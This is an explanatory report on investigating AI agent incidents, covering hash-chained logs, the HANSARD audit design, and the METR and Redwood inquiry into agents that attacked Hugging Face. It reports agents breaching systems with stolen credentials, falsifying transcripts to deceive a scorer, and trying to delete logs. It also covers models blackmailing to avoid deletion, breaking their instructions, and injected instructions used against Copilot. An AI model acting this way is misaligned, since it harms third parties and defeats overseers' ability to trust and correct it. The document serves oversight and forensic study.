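Once a log exists, someone may alter it. A *hash chain* makes later alterations visible. It relies on a hash function, H, which turns any text into a short fixed-length number. The same text always gives the same number, while a small change gives a completely different one. With a secure function such as SHA-256, nobody can feasibly construct a second text that gives the same result. Each entry's hash covers the new record and the hash before it:

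h(t) = H(h(t−1), record(t))

A toy function can show the effect. It multiplies the previous hash by three, adds the number in the new record, squares the total and keeps the last three digits. Suppose the starting value, h(0), is 7, and an agent reads 12 files, deletes 340 lines from a firewall log and sends 1 report.

- h(1): 3 × 7 + 12 = 33, and 33² = 1,089, which gives 089.
- h(2): 3 × 89 + 340 = 607, and 607² = 368,449, which gives 449.
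- h(3): 3 × 449 + 1 = 1,348, and 1,348² = 1,817,104, which gives 104.

Someone now changes the second record to say that the agent deleted 34 lines.

| Record | Hash stored at the time | Hash recalculated after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Reads 12 files | 089 | 089 |
| Deletes ~~340~~ 34 lines | 449 | 601 |
| Sends 1 report | 104 | 416 |

An auditor who recalculates the chain finds the first mismatch at the second record. If the forger also replaces 449 with 601, the third record no longer matches. If the forger replaces both hashes, the log is consistent again, and only someone who kept the original 104 elsewhere can expose the change. A careful operator therefore regularly publishes the latest hash or sends it to an outside party.

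If the logging software were faulty or compromised and wrote "34" in the first place, the chain would run 089, 601, 416 from the start, and every check would pass. A deletion that never reached the log would leave no mismatch either. The chain shows that nobody has changed a record since its hash left the operator's control, but not that the record was true or complete.

Working versions of hash-chained logs exist. The prototype in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) uses SHA-256 and reports the position of the first mismatch. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a system that also anchors its hashes on a blockchain, and explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. Speed is not much of an obstacle. In tests of *AuditWeave* (2026), chained recording took 93 times as long as adding entries to a list, but one processor core handled about 44,600 events a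 second, or roughly 22 microseconds per event. A single step by an agent usually takes tens or hundreds of milliseconds.

### The six agencies' advice on logs

A chain cannot correct a dishonest entry, so it matters who can write to the log. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA (2026), announced *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* on 1 May. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote the guidance with CISA, the US National Security Agency and the cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

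One of its scenarios involves an agent that installs software updates. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent has permission to do both, so it deletes the logs. The agencies advise operators to deny agents write access to logs and to require a person's approval for any request to delete them. In July, OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for the company's security monitoring tool, which showed that the danger is real.

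The agencies want logs to cover prompts, tool calls, memory, internal reasoning, decisions and actions, as well as changes to an agent's identity and privileges. They recommend a unified audit log for exchanges between agents, and several independent monitoring systems to check agents' reports against the logs. They admit that long chains of reasoning and repeated context make such logs huge and hard to search. They propose "storage-efficient logging methods" but do not specify any. The guidance sets no retention period and is not legally binding.

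### HANSARD

*HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) is a more ambitious proposal that assumes the agents under investigation produce the record. It is designed for groups of agents that may belong to different companies, may write misleading explanations of their own conduct, and may have help from part of the logging system.

Before the agents start work, the operator seals and publishes a *readiness profile*. It lists the channels the operator will record, the known channels it will not, and how long it will keep the results. Investigators can then tell evidence that has gone missing from evidence that nobody promised to collect.

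Recording programs called *witnesses* sit outside the agents' control at five points: calls to the model, tool calls, messages between agents, writes to memory, and delegation of tasks. Each witness hash-chains its entries, numbers them in order and continuously publishes summary hashes. The numbering reveals some omissions that a hash chain alone would miss, such as a jump from entry 41 to entry 43. This works only on channels that have a witness. A witness on the official message channel would have missed the notes that OpenAI's agents left in Artifactory, and a witness on tool calls would have recorded those notes as ordinary commands.

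HANSARD assembles the entries into a graph of which agent read, wrote or delegated what. The graph includes an agent's own account of its reasons as something to be explained, never as a cause. While the system runs, three signs can put an action on hold for human approval: a gap in the numbering, unverified outside content entering memory, and a risky action spread across interchangeable agents.

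The last of these matters because of how HANSARD looks for causes. After a harm, investigators replay the recorded events with one agent's actions removed and see whether the harm still occurs. For this they need the random seed, the model version and every tool result. If two agents each stood ready to delete the same file, removing either one changes nothing, so neither appears responsible. Sardianos and colleagues call the deliberate use of this effect *attribution laundering*, and propose a measure of it:

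ρ = (*v*(all agents) − sum of *v*(each agent alone)) / *v*(all agents)

Here *v* is the drop in the probability of harm when investigators remove an agent or group. With the two interchangeable agents, *v* is 1 for the pair and 0 for each alone, so ρ = 1 and the harm came from the combination. If the harm had needed both agents, removing either would have prevented it, and ρ would be (1 − 2) / 1 = −1.

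Finally, the design limits what investigators may claim.

| Tier | Evidence | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | A plausible story built from the trace | Hypotheses only |
| E1 | A sealed record from one witness, with proof that nothing is altered or missing | A description of what the witness recorded |
| E2 | E1 plus replay | A claim about the cause |
| E3 | E2 plus independent witnesses in separate organisations | Naming a responsible party |

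An operator with no sealed records can never rise above E0, however good the later investigation. This rule is probably too strict, because without sealed records the July attribution would count only as a hypothesis, even though evidence from two companies matched on three points and OpenAI accepted responsibility.

HANSARD's most practical idea for the retention dispute is that a provider could delete a session's content on schedule but keep its hash for years. The hash cannot be used to recover the content, but it can show whether a copy kept by the customer matches the original. If customers stored the content themselves, they could not edit the evidence undetected, though they could still destroy it.

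Nobody has yet tested the whole design. Sardianos and colleagues call it "an architecture, not a system" and name several unsolved problems. Replay may not work for commercial models that change without notice. Operators often run duplicate agents for reliability, which would look like laundering and could set off constant alarms. Nobody knows whether recording all five points is feasible in a busy system.

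## Reconstructing events from agent transcripts

If a single agent misbehaves, an investigator can read its whole transcript. In July 2026, hundreds of agents took part in the same attack, many ran for days, and each saw only part of what the others were doing. Investigators had to piece the events together from many transcripts and then estimate how much was missing.

The fullest public example of this work is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They published it on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's technical report.

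### The METR and Redwood inquiry

On 29 July, the investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what the agents did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they tried to conceal their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the nature of the ExploitGym test contributed. OpenAI asked for the last question. The agreement left out OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its repairs, as well as how training had produced the behaviour and whether the incident was part of a wider pattern.

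The three investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits and spoke with nine researchers in some depth. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they asked for data and OpenAI supplied it. METR took no payment, but it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the material.

| Visit | Evidence available | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 transcripts, later about 285; 150,000 message-board entries, later 1.2 million | No confident conclusions |
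| 5–6 August | The same 285 transcripts and 1.2 million entries | Approximate times for events; a finding that most of the relevant transcripts were missing |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million entries | A nearly complete chronology |

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 of them used the main message board between 8 and 13 July and sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours, and more than 90% of them took part. The research model powered about 95% of the agents involved, and GPT-5.6 Sol powered the rest.

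The inquiry also gave some details of the agents' prompt, which OpenAI's technical report left out. According to the investigators, each agent was clearly instructed to use only one specified flaw to break into its target, and was warned that any other approach would fail the task.

Their chronology shows that most of the attackers had already stopped when Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July. A large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment, at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, and the eleven most important coordinators had all stopped by early that day. The investigators suspect that an outside process killed these runs, but they do not know what it was.

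### Choosing the transcripts

OpenAI collected the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of known steps in the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. This kind of search can easily miss agents that contributed in ways investigators don't already know about, perhaps by assigning work.

For the third visit, OpenAI used a simpler rule. It selected every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that contained the message board's location followed by "zz", the letters agents used to begin their messages. This produced 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. Outsiders can judge a rule like this more easily because it does not depend on anyone's theory of the attack.

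The same two letters, "zz", helped the investigators isolate the messages. OpenAI's copy of the relevant part of Artifactory held about 20 million entries, of which 1.2 million began with "zz". Because agents wrote messages as folder names, a single file could take up hundreds or thousands of entries. After reassembling these pieces, the investigators had about 6,000 files and 63,000 other messages. With help from an OpenAI researcher, they also examined the 18.8 million entries that their filter had excluded. Most of these seemed related to cheating on cybersecurity tasks but did not look like messages.

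### Linking messages to agents and times

Messages on the board often made little sense alone. To interpret one, the investigators looked for the tool call that had posted it and read the agent's reasoning at that point. They then looked for other agents that had read the message and checked whether it changed those agents' behavior.

In this way they traced the attack back to a request made on the morning of 9 July. The agent that had started the board had noticed a restricted dataset on Hugging Face and asked whether anyone had credentials for the platform. The agent that posted credentials on 10 July was responding to this request, and it made the first breach the next morning. Hundreds of other agents then stopped what they were doing to join in. Hugging Face's recovered logs could not have shown why the agents had started looking.

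The investigators also used tracing to roughly estimate one coordinator's influence. Of 30 agents picked at random, 9 had received assignments that originated with this coordinator, directly or through others. With so few agents sampled, the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 49%.

The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said that it could not recover those quickly enough, so the investigators estimated them. They looked for moments when an agent had happened to learn the time, for example by asking its computer for the date, and used these as fixed points. They assumed that the steps between two fixed points were evenly spaced:

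time of step *n* = *t*₁ + (*t*₂ − *t*₁) × (*n* − *n*₁) / (*n*₂ − *n*₁)

Here *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the steps with known times *t*₁ and *t*₂. If an agent's 200th step happened at 14:00 and its 260th at 14:30, the formula gives 14:15 for the 230th.

The investigators tested the method by hiding a known time, estimating it from its neighbours and comparing the estimate with the true time. Over about 139,000 tests, half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds of the true time and 99.8% were within five minutes, while the worst was off by about nine hours. These results somewhat overstate the method's accuracy, because known times tend to cluster and the test worked only where other known times were nearby. OpenAI also looked up the exact times of 20 actions, and the estimates for the ten that fell between fixed points were accurate to within a few minutes.

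The time estimates are accurate enough to show that the request for credentials came before the attack, but not to show which of two agents made a discovery first if they did so only minutes apart. In one case, an action appeared to predate the message board. The investigators attributed this to a transcript in the wrong order, a bad time estimate or a misclassified action.

### Estimating how much is missing

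During the second visit, the investigators tested whether their 285 transcripts were enough. They drew 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages were about the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators found the writers of only three. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six. It then repeated the test with about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack, and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the agents' activity. The third visit began three days after OpenAI shared this result, and on that visit it supplied the larger set of transcripts.

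The investigators tested that set in the same way. This time they found the exact action behind 93 of 100 messages. For another six, they identified the agent but not the action, mostly because part of its transcript was missing. They could not trace the last message at all. (Their detailed breakdown adds up to 101, so it probably counts one message twice.)

A sample like this cannot give the exact share that is missing, but it can set limits on it. Suppose that the transcripts lack the agents behind a share *m* of all messages. The chance that a random sample of 100 includes no more than one of those messages is:

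(1 − *m*)¹⁰⁰ + 100*m*(1 − *m*)⁹⁹

If the missing share *m* were 2%, this result would occur about 40% of the time, so it fits that value well. If *m* were 5.5%, it would occur only about 2.4% of the time. A 95% confidence interval conventionally excludes values that would make a result this extreme less than 2.5% likely in either direction, so 5.5% falls just outside it. On that basis, the transcripts include the agents behind between about 95% and nearly 100% of messages.

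Wijk and colleagues put the figure at "well over 95%", slightly more than the sample alone can support. For exact actions, 93 out of 100 gives an interval of about 86% to 97%, which includes their estimate of a bit over 90%. With 1,000 messages and the same 1% untraced, they could have ruled out a true untraced share above about 2%.

The interval accounts only for sampling error. It assumes that the matches, which an AI agent made, are correct. If that agent wrongly linked messages to agents, the transcripts would look more complete than they were.

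The sample also came from a single board, and agents communicated elsewhere. OpenAI estimates that this board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages that agents exchanged through Artifactory. Some agents also passed files through outside services. Nobody has given a precise figure for those, but the investigators' scans suggest that they carried only a small minority of the relevant communication.

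Anthropic had a similar problem when it searched for cases in which its Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. It first used an AI agent to find transcripts, scanned about 141,000 of them, and disclosed three incidents on 30 July. The search had missed a set from tests with internet access. Anthropic noticed them in August, while gathering material for METR, and found a fourth incident that dated from January.

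Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. It checked them for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that this check flagged. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

It is reassuring that the scan found all four known cases, but four cases are too few to test a search well. A method that detects only 40% of such incidents would find all four about 2.5% of the time, so by the same convention the result cannot rule out a detection rate that low. Anthropic could have learned more by planting a few hundred artificial incidents among the transcripts and counting how many the scan caught.

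### Using AI to read the evidence

Many of the July transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, which would take 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. If all 1,300 transcripts were that long, reading them would take 65,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for more than 30 people.

The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which searched the full set of transcripts in twelve sweeps, each for one kind of behaviour. The agents listed relevant passages, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another agent then read the highest-rated passages and some chosen at random, and wrote up its conclusions. The investigators checked what they could by hand.

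The figure of 700 attackers comes from one of these sweeps, so it depends on what the model counted as taking part. Another sweep searched for agents that had considered warning a human. It returned ten passages, of which only three to six were real examples, and none of those agents warned anyone.

The AI analysts made serious mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Together the analysts produced well over a thousand pages, more than three people could check in the time available, and the investigators did not read much of the analysis from several of the sweeps.

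The AI analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository, with a harmless-sounding description. The analyst's account did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analyst to review the case, it suggested that the first may have overstated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

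Anthropic observed a related weakness when it tested a new monitor on its own incidents. The monitor missed the incident that worried the company most because the model's written reasoning led it to treat the attack as simulated.

Using GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze the transcripts created another risk. The model had powered about 5% of the attacking agents, and the investigators could not rule out that it misled them about the others. They noticed no lies but were not confident that they would have noticed them. Having another developer's model repeat part of the analysis would reduce this risk, but OpenAI would have to let a competitor's model read its confidential transcripts.

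Wijk and colleagues believe a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors. They also say they could not have done a similar investigation in the same time without AI. Their headline numbers are best treated as good estimates. The findings they checked by hand, such as the quoted reasoning of particular agents, are more reliable than the totals.

### Evidence that agents could alter

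About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified records of the agents' actions. The agents were trying to deceive an automated scorer that they wrongly believed would read their transcripts. The investigators found only rare and weak signs that any agent was trying to deceive people, and all the falsifications they found were small, obvious tests.

The true share is probably higher than 7%. The investigators' first search for deception missed this behaviour entirely, and their later, dedicated search missed at least one case they knew about. More skilful falsification would also be harder to find. Wijk and colleagues argue that if agents had succeeded at something much more ambitious, they would have left traces of intermediate attempts, and the investigators saw none. This argument is reasonable, but it relies on the same AI analysts to notice those attempts.

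The agents' chains of thought provided a partial check. A sweep found no agent trying to manipulate its written reasoning to fool the scorer, so investigators could compare an agent's apparent actions with what it wrote about them. Hugging Face's records provided another check because they came from a different company. Both those records and the transcripts show that the agents lost access on 13 July.

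Some agents also tried to delete or rewrite earlier records. The investigators found no successful attempt, and the logs that agents could reach were separate from the transcripts the investigators read. The investigators were less sure about the message board. Agents had gained administrator access to the machines that hosted it by 19 July, and OpenAI copied it on 20 July. The investigators had no transcripts from after 13 July, so they could not check whether agents had used this access to remove messages. They thought this was unlikely, but a tamper-evident log with its hashes stored elsewhere would have shown whether it had happened.

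### Whether the inquiry was too narrow

Jackson and Ford objected that the period OpenAI had set for the inquiry was too short, as it excluded the warnings in May and the alert of 19 July. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, the blogger thezvi (2026) found the independent report far more revealing than OpenAI's own, which he criticised for its lack of reflection on decision making and safety culture. The independent inquiry could not make up for this omission because its seven questions did not cover those subjects.

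The two days OpenAI first offered were also far too short. If the investigators had stopped then, they would have had transcripts covering less than a third of the relevant activity and would not have known about the falsified records. On 3 August they sent OpenAI a proposal for a more complete set of data, but said they could proceed without it if they described the limitations. OpenAI chose the quicker option, and provided most of what they needed only after the sampling exercise had shown how much was missing.

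The investigators could not run the research model either, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. They could read what its agents had done, but could not test whether the agents would have behaved differently in other circumstances.

OpenAI could redact any nonpublic information. It limited the investigators to thirty verbatim quotations from the agents' reasoning, so they paraphrased the rest. It also withheld some details of how the research model was trained and used. The investigators had the right to describe the scope and terms of their work. They state that, apart from the redactions they mention, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

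Wijk and colleagues defend the arrangement. They say OpenAI answered questions openly, extended the inquiry twice and handed over more than a thousand unredacted transcripts while its own investigation was still under way. They consider this an excellent precedent. They also admit to a conflict, because they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. They say this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their substantive conclusions.

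The extra visits address much of the complaint about time, at least for the week of the attack, but not the complaint about scope. They depended on OpenAI's goodwill, because the original agreement promised only two days. A company with more to hide could have kept to those terms, and the public would have received a report based on 285 transcripts.

### Longer inquiries and resident evaluators

METR obtained broader terms for its next inquiry. Anthropic agreed to let it investigate all four Claude incidents for eight weeks, extendable by mutual agreement. METR can examine transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. These terms lift two of the main restrictions METR faced in the OpenAI inquiry.

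Evaluators can also be in place before anything goes wrong. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to employees'. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment and a workspace in Anthropic's offices. Such a team could save time after an incident. The investigators at OpenAI began nine days after the company linked its agents to the attack, and spent much of their first two visits working out what data they had been given. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, cautioned that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

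*Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto the resident team's conclusions. It had that power over an earlier review, in October, when *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed a section of an internal company report. The terms let Anthropic block publication or redact any part of the review, but it did neither.

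Some information remains private despite the loss of the veto. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concerns how much AI is speeding up the company's research, not an incident, but it shows how redaction can work when evaluators have deep access. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose these redactions, and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know which parts of the argument they have to take on trust.

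## Finding the cause of an AI system's behaviour

Transcripts can show that an agent stole a credential and what it wrote beforehand, but they do not establish why, because a model's written reasoning may omit what influenced its actions. The METR and Redwood inquiry reconstructed the July attack in detail, but how training had produced the behaviour was outside its scope.

The search for a cause, or *diagnosis*, matters because the cause determines which repair will work. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, gives the example of a model that deletes the code that monitors it. If the model was only trying to make the system faster, a filter that holds destructive commands until a person approves them should be enough. If the model was deliberately escaping oversight, it would probably find a way around the filter.

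### Candidate causes

Dehghantanha and Homayoun list several kinds of attack as possible causes, along with drift and the null hypothesis that a sound model produced a harmful output. The table adds two causes that matter for agents, a faulty task and a tendency that ordinary training has rewarded.

| Cause | What happened | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Injected instructions | Someone put instructions in an email, page or document that the agent read | The text is in the recorded context, and removing it stops the behaviour |
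| Poisoned training data | Someone planted examples in the data | Retraining without those examples removes the behaviour |
| Hidden backdoor | Someone trained the model to misbehave when it meets a trigger | The behaviour appears with the trigger and not without it, in otherwise identical contexts |
| Substituted model | A different or altered model answered | The weights do not match the approved copy |
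| Drift | Updates to the model, or changes in what it reads, altered its behaviour over time | An earlier version, or earlier documents, give a different result |
| Faulty task or environment | The task was impossible as set, or a barrier was missing | Repairing the task or barrier stops the behaviour |
| Learned tendency | Ordinary training rewarded the behaviour | It appears in unrelated tasks and grows more common during training |
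| Sound model, harmful output | Everything worked as built | Configuration and inputs check out, and the other tests find nothing |

Injected instructions are often the easiest cause to test if someone logged the context. Ezell and colleagues describe security testers who emailed malicious instructions to a user of Microsoft 365 Copilot and could then extract sensitive information without the user's knowledge. An investigator with the logs can find the email, delete it from the context and run the agent again to see whether its behaviour changes. The context also contains the evidence of a jailbreak, in which users word their own requests to get past a model's safety training, so the log needs to show who supplied each passage to distinguish the two.

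Poisoned data and learned tendencies are harder to tell apart because the effects of both are in the weights and remain when any document is removed from the context. They differ in where the training examples came from and whether someone planted them on purpose, and tests of the model alone cannot show this.

Several causes can also combine to produce an incident. According to TechFeed, Anthropic had told Claude in its prompt that the test environment was a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the internet reachable. That error explains how Claude reached three real organisations, but not why Claude Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising that it had probably reached a real production system.

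People disagree about which cause to emphasise in such cases. One critic quoted in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* argued that people had built agents to hack, placed them in flawed or permissive environments, and got what they asked for. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, pointed out that agents from several developers had repeatedly taken routes that their operators had not authorised. A faulty environment can explain one incident, but a pattern across companies suggests that something common to their training methods also contributes.

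### Which tests each level of access permits

An investigator's access determines which of these causes they can test. Dehghantanha and Homayoun's process model, published in August 2026, matches tests to the three levels of access and grades the findings.

| Access | Main tests | What a finding can support |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | Tracing behaviour to training data; comparing weights with a known good copy; probing internal activity; checking for backdoors | A claim about the cause, potentially with high confidence |
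| Grey-box | Matching logs with one another; reconstructing the path of an injected instruction or poisoned document; replaying inputs; testing for drift | A partial explanation, with medium confidence |
| Black-box | Repeated queries; statistics on outputs; experiments on a substitute model | A pattern of behaviour, with low confidence about its cause |

These grades describe how far an investigator can get, not how well a given test performs. In the invented case of the financial assistant, for example, the provider would need a further check, such as retraining, to justify its high confidence, because the published error rates for tracing behaviour to training data are too high. A company with only grey-box access might reach a firmer conclusion if it could remove one sentence from the context and the behaviour then disappeared in repeated runs.

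### Replaying a run with one factor changed

To replay a run, investigators restore the context and environment as they were just before the behaviour, change one thing, and let the agent continue. Because outputs vary between runs, they run the original and altered versions many times each and compare how often the behaviour occurs. The difference between the two rates estimates the effect of the change.

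*If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a study by Hopman and colleagues that placed Claude Opus 4.1 in a scenario where it faced deletion and could blackmail someone to prevent it. The prompt included an instruction for the model to consider what its situation implied for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. When the researchers removed that instruction, the blackmail rate fell from 86% to 18%, so the instruction accounted for much of the behaviour but not all of it.

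Small numbers of replays can mislead investigators. Suppose a behaviour normally appears in 13% of runs and the investigators' change has no effect. There is still about a 6% chance that the behaviour won't appear in any of 20 altered runs (0.87²⁰ ≈ 0.06). With 50 runs, the chance falls to about 0.1%.

That 13% comes from a case in the same post, in which researchers asked Kimi K2 Thinking, an openly downloadable model, to add an automatic check to a software library and save its changes. Existing errors in the library blocked the save. In 13% of runs, the model used a workaround that violated its instructions instead of fixing the errors, and its reasoning often included remarks that fixing them would be a lot of work.

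The researchers used this remark to make predictions. If the amount of work was the cause, fewer errors should lead to fewer workarounds, and they did. If the model had misunderstood the task, it should sometimes advise against fixing the errors when someone described the situation in the third person, but it never did. The researchers also let the model choose how much of its work a reviewer would see, and it did not choose a narrower review more often after cheating. They concluded that the model was avoiding work but found no substantial evidence that it knowingly acted against the developer's wishes. They cautioned that it might have recognised the test or misunderstood the choice.

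*Model Incrimination* turns this approach into a two-step protocol of reading the chain of thought for hypotheses and then testing them by changing the environment. The paper applies the protocol in six settings, none of which had an independent record of the true cause, so it relies on several experiments pointing to the same answer. This is a reasonable standard, but it means nobody can yet say how often the method gets the cause wrong.

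The post lists ten alarming behaviours with explanations it describes as benign. The examples were selected to make that point, so they do not show how often alarming behaviour has a benign explanation. Some of the explanations are not very reassuring. For example, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos Preview took overly aggressive actions because its drive to complete the user's task outweighed the risks. An agent can break into a company for the same reason without wanting to harm anyone.

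To replay an agent's run, investigators need a snapshot of the agent's files as well as the transcript. Any outside service the agent used may have changed since the run. A language model can imitate the original service, but this makes the replay less faithful. Investigators also need to be able to run the agent's model, which METR and Redwood could not do because OpenAI had encrypted it.

OpenAI ran a related test after the incident. It measured how often models attacked infrastructure outside their task during ExploitGym, first with the simple prompts it uses to evaluate research models and then with the software and system prompt of a commercial product. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold with the commercial setup. But OpenAI changed the software and the prompt together, so the result does not show which of them made the difference.

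### Tracing behaviour to training data

If changing the context makes little difference, the cause may lie in training. The direct test is to remove a training example, train the model again and see whether the behaviour changes. Nobody can afford to do this for every example in a large dataset. *Influence functions* estimate the result from the model that already exists. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the formula as:

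I(z, z′) = ∇L(θ\*, z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(θ\*, z)

- z is a training example, and z′ is the output under investigation.
- θ\* is the set of weights that training produced.
- L is the *loss*, a measure of how badly the model predicts a text.
- ∇L is the *gradient*, a list with one number for each weight, giving the rate at which the loss would change if that weight increased slightly.
- H, the *Hessian*, records how the average gradient over the training data changes as the weights move. Its inverse, H⁻¹, turns the pull of one example into an estimate of how far the weights would move without it.
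- The raised T means that the two sides are multiplied entry by entry and added up, which gives a single score.

A positive score means that removing the example would make the model worse at producing z′, so the example probably helped teach the model to do so.

A toy model with a single weight shows the arithmetic. Training sets the weight to the average of three examples, 2, 4 and 9, so θ\* = 5. The loss on a number x is ½(θ − x)², the gradient is θ − x, and H is 1. The example that most helped the model to predict 8 is 9. The gradient is −3 for 8 and −4 for 9, so the score for 9 is −3 × 1 × −4 = 12, the highest of the three. Dividing an example's score by the number of examples predicts how much the loss on 8 will change if the model is retrained without that example.

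| Example removed | Score | Predicted change in loss | Actual change after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −9 | −3 | −3.4 |
| 4 | −3 | −1 | −1.4 |
| 9 | 12 | +4 | +8 |

The scores put the examples in the right order, but the formula predicts only half the true effect of removing 9.

For a model with 7 billion weights, H would have 49 quintillion entries, so every practical method uses a rough approximation of it. The formula also assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss, which rarely happens in neural networks. Finally, it estimates the effect of removing one example at a time. If fifty documents have the same effect on the model, removing any one of them may change nothing, even though together they cause the behaviour.

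### How reliable the tracing is

*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence that these methods work, because it checks the scores by retraining. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on bad career advice gave harmful answers to 45% of unrelated questions. Removing a random fifth of the examples made little difference. Removing the most influential fifth cut the rate to 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. The scores clearly contained information about the cause, but removing the most influential fifth left most of the harm in place because all of the examples were bad advice.

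In the same study, scores calculated on one model were less useful for filtering another model's data. This is a problem for an outside investigator who has only a substitute for the model that caused the harm.

Other tests check whether a method can find examples that researchers already know to be responsible. Sindlinger and colleagues trained small models with and without the sentences that showed a particular grammatical pattern or stated a fact. They then looked at the ten examples that each method ranked highest for something only the first model had learned. For one grammatical pattern, up to 86% of these examples contained the pattern, compared with at most 35% for facts. Many of the other examples were indirectly relevant, such as sentences that named Paris but not France. On another grammatical pattern, a keyword search scored 100%, while the best influence method scored 30%. Sindlinger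 and colleagues also cite an earlier study of models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, in which documents supporting a fact appeared among the top 500 in only 30–55% of cases.

The training documents responsible for a behaviour are harder to find when many of them teach the same thing. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, taught a 4-billion-parameter model invented facts, so they knew which documents were responsible. When one document taught each fact, a method called TRAK found about 90% of the documents. With 50 documents per fact, it found fewer than 10%. The share found by another method, EK-FAC, fell less sharply, from 70% to 45%. An attacker could exploit this weakness by spreading poison across many differently worded documents.

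Only a few words in each document carried the fact, and the usual methods averaged their scores with those of all the irrelevant words. The standard loss also gives very small gradients for words that the model already predicts confidently. Yu and colleagues partly remedied this by changing the loss and counting only the highest-scoring words, which raised the share of documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points.

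The July case raises a harder problem, because OpenAI suspects *reinforcement learning*, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) used this kind of training to teach a 1.5-billion-parameter model to answer the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". Several methods seemed to find the responsible stage of training, scoring more than four times as well as chance. But so did a control that ranked training steps by the size of their gradients, without using any information about the behaviour, and it matched or beat the best real method in two of three training runs. When Nautiyal tried to identify the individual attempts responsible, the results changed from one run to the next.

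Results on naturally occurring behaviours conflict. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* examines a 7-billion-parameter model that had begun to comply with harmful requests it had previously refused. Researchers identified training examples that seemed responsible, removed them and retrained the model, and the behaviour became significantly less common. By contrast, *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* reports that standard methods did no better than random selection on most behaviours. Removing 10% of the documents did not make a model say "Your feelings are valid" any less often, although fewer than 0.2% of documents contained the relevant words.

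One likely explanation is that the first behaviour came from a small part of the data, while the second could arise from many parts of it. The second study found that training on a narrow subset alone could reproduce most general assistant-like behaviours. If any of several subsets is enough to produce a behaviour, removing one of them will not prevent it.

According to *Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, attribution also helped Anthropic find in 2025 that certain training datasets had caused its commercial model, Claude, to present details from fictional stories about misaligned AI as real. In incident work, investigators can best use attribution to shortlist suspect data, which they then test by retraining. They should also choose their methods in advance, because someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their preferred claim, as *On Representational and Functional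 Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns.

### Probing activations and comparing versions

*Activations* are the numbers that a model computes internally as it processes a text. A *probe* is a simple classifier that learns to recognise a concept in those activations. An investigator might train a probe on examples where a model does and does not treat its situation as a test, then apply it to the activations from just before an agent attacked a real company.

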